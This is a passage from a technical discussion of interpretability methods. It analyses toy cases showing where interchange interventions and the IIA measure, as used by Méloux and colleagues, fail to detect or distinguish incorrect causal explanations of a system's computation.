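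In the first two cases, the explanation omits a part of the system that can influence the result. The backup path in case 2 is the simplest example. The explanation states that the output copies a variable m, but the system actually computes

y = m or (exactly one of a and b is true).

a and b are not part of the explanation, and they never trigger the second path in normal runs, so swapping m gives the predicted output whichever inputs the experimenter uses. The error appears only when the experimenter changes a and b directly. If each is set to true or false at random, the path is active half the time, and the output is then wrong whenever m is false.

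Swaps at the claimed site therefore can't show that nothing else affects the output. Showing that requires the should-stay tests on omitted components described earlier, and a failure in one of those tests still needs careful interpretation. The resource in case 1 could vary in reality, in which case the explanation has missed a real cause. If a and b can never differ on an admissible input, case 2 is more like the planted pathways, and the explanation remains correct about normal operation.

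Case 5 concerns a variable M that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the inputs produce only 0 and 2. In the correct explanation, the output switches on when M is at least 2, and in the incorrect one, when M is at least 1. The two disagree only when M is 1. An ordinary interchange intervention can't set M to 1, because it copies only values that some input has produced. Since the IIA measure of Méloux and colleagues did detect the error, it presumably used states that no input produces. With natural sources only, the evidence supports both thresholds equally, and the choice between them matters only to someone who plans to set M to 1 directly.

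In the same case, testing the components outside the explanation also had a drawback. Méloux and colleagues found that disturbing these components sometimes pushed the system into the region of the unreachable states, which raised the measured error of the correct explanation and made it harder to distinguish from the incorrect one.

Case 3 is less serious than it looks. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. With x = 1 in the base and x = 2 in the source, replacing the base's m with the source's gives z = 7 in both. The two versions of m carry the same information on different scales, like a bit and its negation, so no swap between inputs can distinguish them. Setting m to 6 by hand does, because z is then 9 in the system and 7 in the explanation. The difference in scale doesn't affect a claim that the site determines x, but it matters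 to an experimenter who wants to set the variable to a chosen number.

In case 6, by contrast, swaps can expose the error. In the system, m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, but the explanation has y depend on x alone. Copying m from x = 2 into a run with x = 1 changes y from 5 to 8, but under the explanation y should stay at 5. A should-stay test at m would catch this, so the miss must come from how Méloux and colleagues computed IIA.
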